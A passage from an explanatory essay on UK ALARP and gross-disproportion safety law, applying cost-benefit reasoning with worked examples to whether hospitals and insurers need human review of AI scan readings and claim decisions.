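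The Taskforce traces part of the problem to a single calculation. ONR considers a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death broadly acceptable, and it assumes that radiation adds a 5% risk of death per sievert, even at tiny doses. Dividing the first by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain already receives. ONR treats the target as the point where its inspectors stop pressing for lower doses, but the Taskforce found that the industry treats it as something to achieve.

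The Taskforce also found the case law inconsistent. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* notes. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The Taskforce recommended dropping "grossly" and asking what is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do, the cost of the measure and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity.

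The UK government has chosen a narrower change. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, to consult by the summer of 2026 and to settle the wording by the end of the year. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress and that some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. ONR expects to publish its revised safety principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

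A proportionality test with a factor of 1 would let the hospital in the example refuse the £25 review. Under the Taskforce's version, the hospital might still have to do the review, because a regulator could give extra weight to the severity of the harm.

### Objections to valuing lives in money

Many people find it wrong to put a price on a life. The usual reply is that a hospital can't avoid doing so. If it declines a £25 review, it has decided not to spend £5 million to save a life, even if no one writes that number down. But that doesn't justify basing the price on willingness to pay. Rich people will pay more for safety than poor people because they have more money. Governments partly avoid this problem by using one average value for everyone, but that can make poorer people pay for more safety than they would choose.

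A single value for every life also does not reflect how long the person would have lived. If review gave each patient it saved ten more years, and a year of life was worth £60,000, a saved life would be worth £600,000. The scan review would then be worth £3, or £9 with a factor of 3, and the hospital could refuse it. Supporters of a single value answer that an 80-year-old deserves the same protection as anyone else. The American commission faced a similar choice about children.

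The most serious objection is that an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose all the AI's misses occur in the 1% of patients who have a rare condition. The average risk of death is still 1 in 100,000 per scan, but for these patients it is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit for the public if they have one scan a year. The tolerability limit would reveal this problem, and so would the break-even rule if the hospital applied it to this group alone, because each review of their scans would be worth £1,000. The fault lies in averaging across all patients, and a hospital can correct it only if it knows which patients the software fails.

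### Applying the method to AI review

The 1974 Act applies to all employers in Great Britain and all health and safety risks, so it covers AI that can injure people at work or the public. AI is also starting to be used in safety assessments. The UK government wants nuclear operators to adopt "expert-led AI-enabled safety analysis". If such a system underestimated a risk, the operator could wrongly conclude that a safety measure cost too much.

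Employers usually settle ALARP questions by following established good practice rather than by calculation. HSE doesn't let them use a cost-benefit analysis to reject that practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. A breast-screening programme that wanted to withdraw its second reader would need evidence like that from the Swedish mammography trial. Newer uses of AI may have no established practice to follow. In novel cases, ONR treats existing practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed justification.

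ONR also prefers engineered protection to administrative controls, which include training, procedures and, presumably, human review. The hospital should therefore consider improving its software first. An upgrade that halved the misses would save five lives per million scans, as many as review would, and would be cheaper if it cost less than £25 a scan. After the upgrade, review would be worth only £5 a scan, or £15 with a factor of 3. Both are less than the £25 it costs, so the hospital could do without review.

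All this assumes that the hospital knows what share of misses its radiologists catch (the detection rate, d). With a factor of 3, review is required only if d is above 42%. Misses are so rare that the hospital would need to follow up about a million scans to see 100 of them. It could measure d by planting missed findings, but that wouldn't show what share of real misses are fatal. Cautious assumptions don't help much, because assuming that the radiologists are good makes review look necessary, while assuming that they are poor makes the remaining risk look higher and another measure look better.

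Wrongful refusals fit the method even less well. The ALARP duty concerns health and safety, so a refusal that costs the patient only money falls outside it. HSE values injuries at between £300 for cuts and bruises and £207,200 for permanent incapacity, at 2003 prices, but its table has no entry for an unpaid bill. Tripling the invented insurer's whole $1,500 loss per error would therefore apply the factor to losses it was not meant to cover.

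However, a few refusals may cause deaths, which could change whether review is worthwhile. Suppose the $1,500 average loss excludes deaths, and one in 10,000 of the insurer's errors is fatal, which means one death a year without review. At $14.2 million per life, deaths add $1,420 to the average loss, almost doubling it. Reviewing a low-risk claim is then worth $2.92, still less than its $5 cost. But if the deaths alone are weighted by a factor of 3, the review is worth $5.76, and the insurer should review every claim it automates.

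The insurer could hardly confirm such a death rate from its own records. With an average of one death a year, there would be a 37% chance of none in any given year, and the family of a patient who did die might never connect the death with a refused claim.
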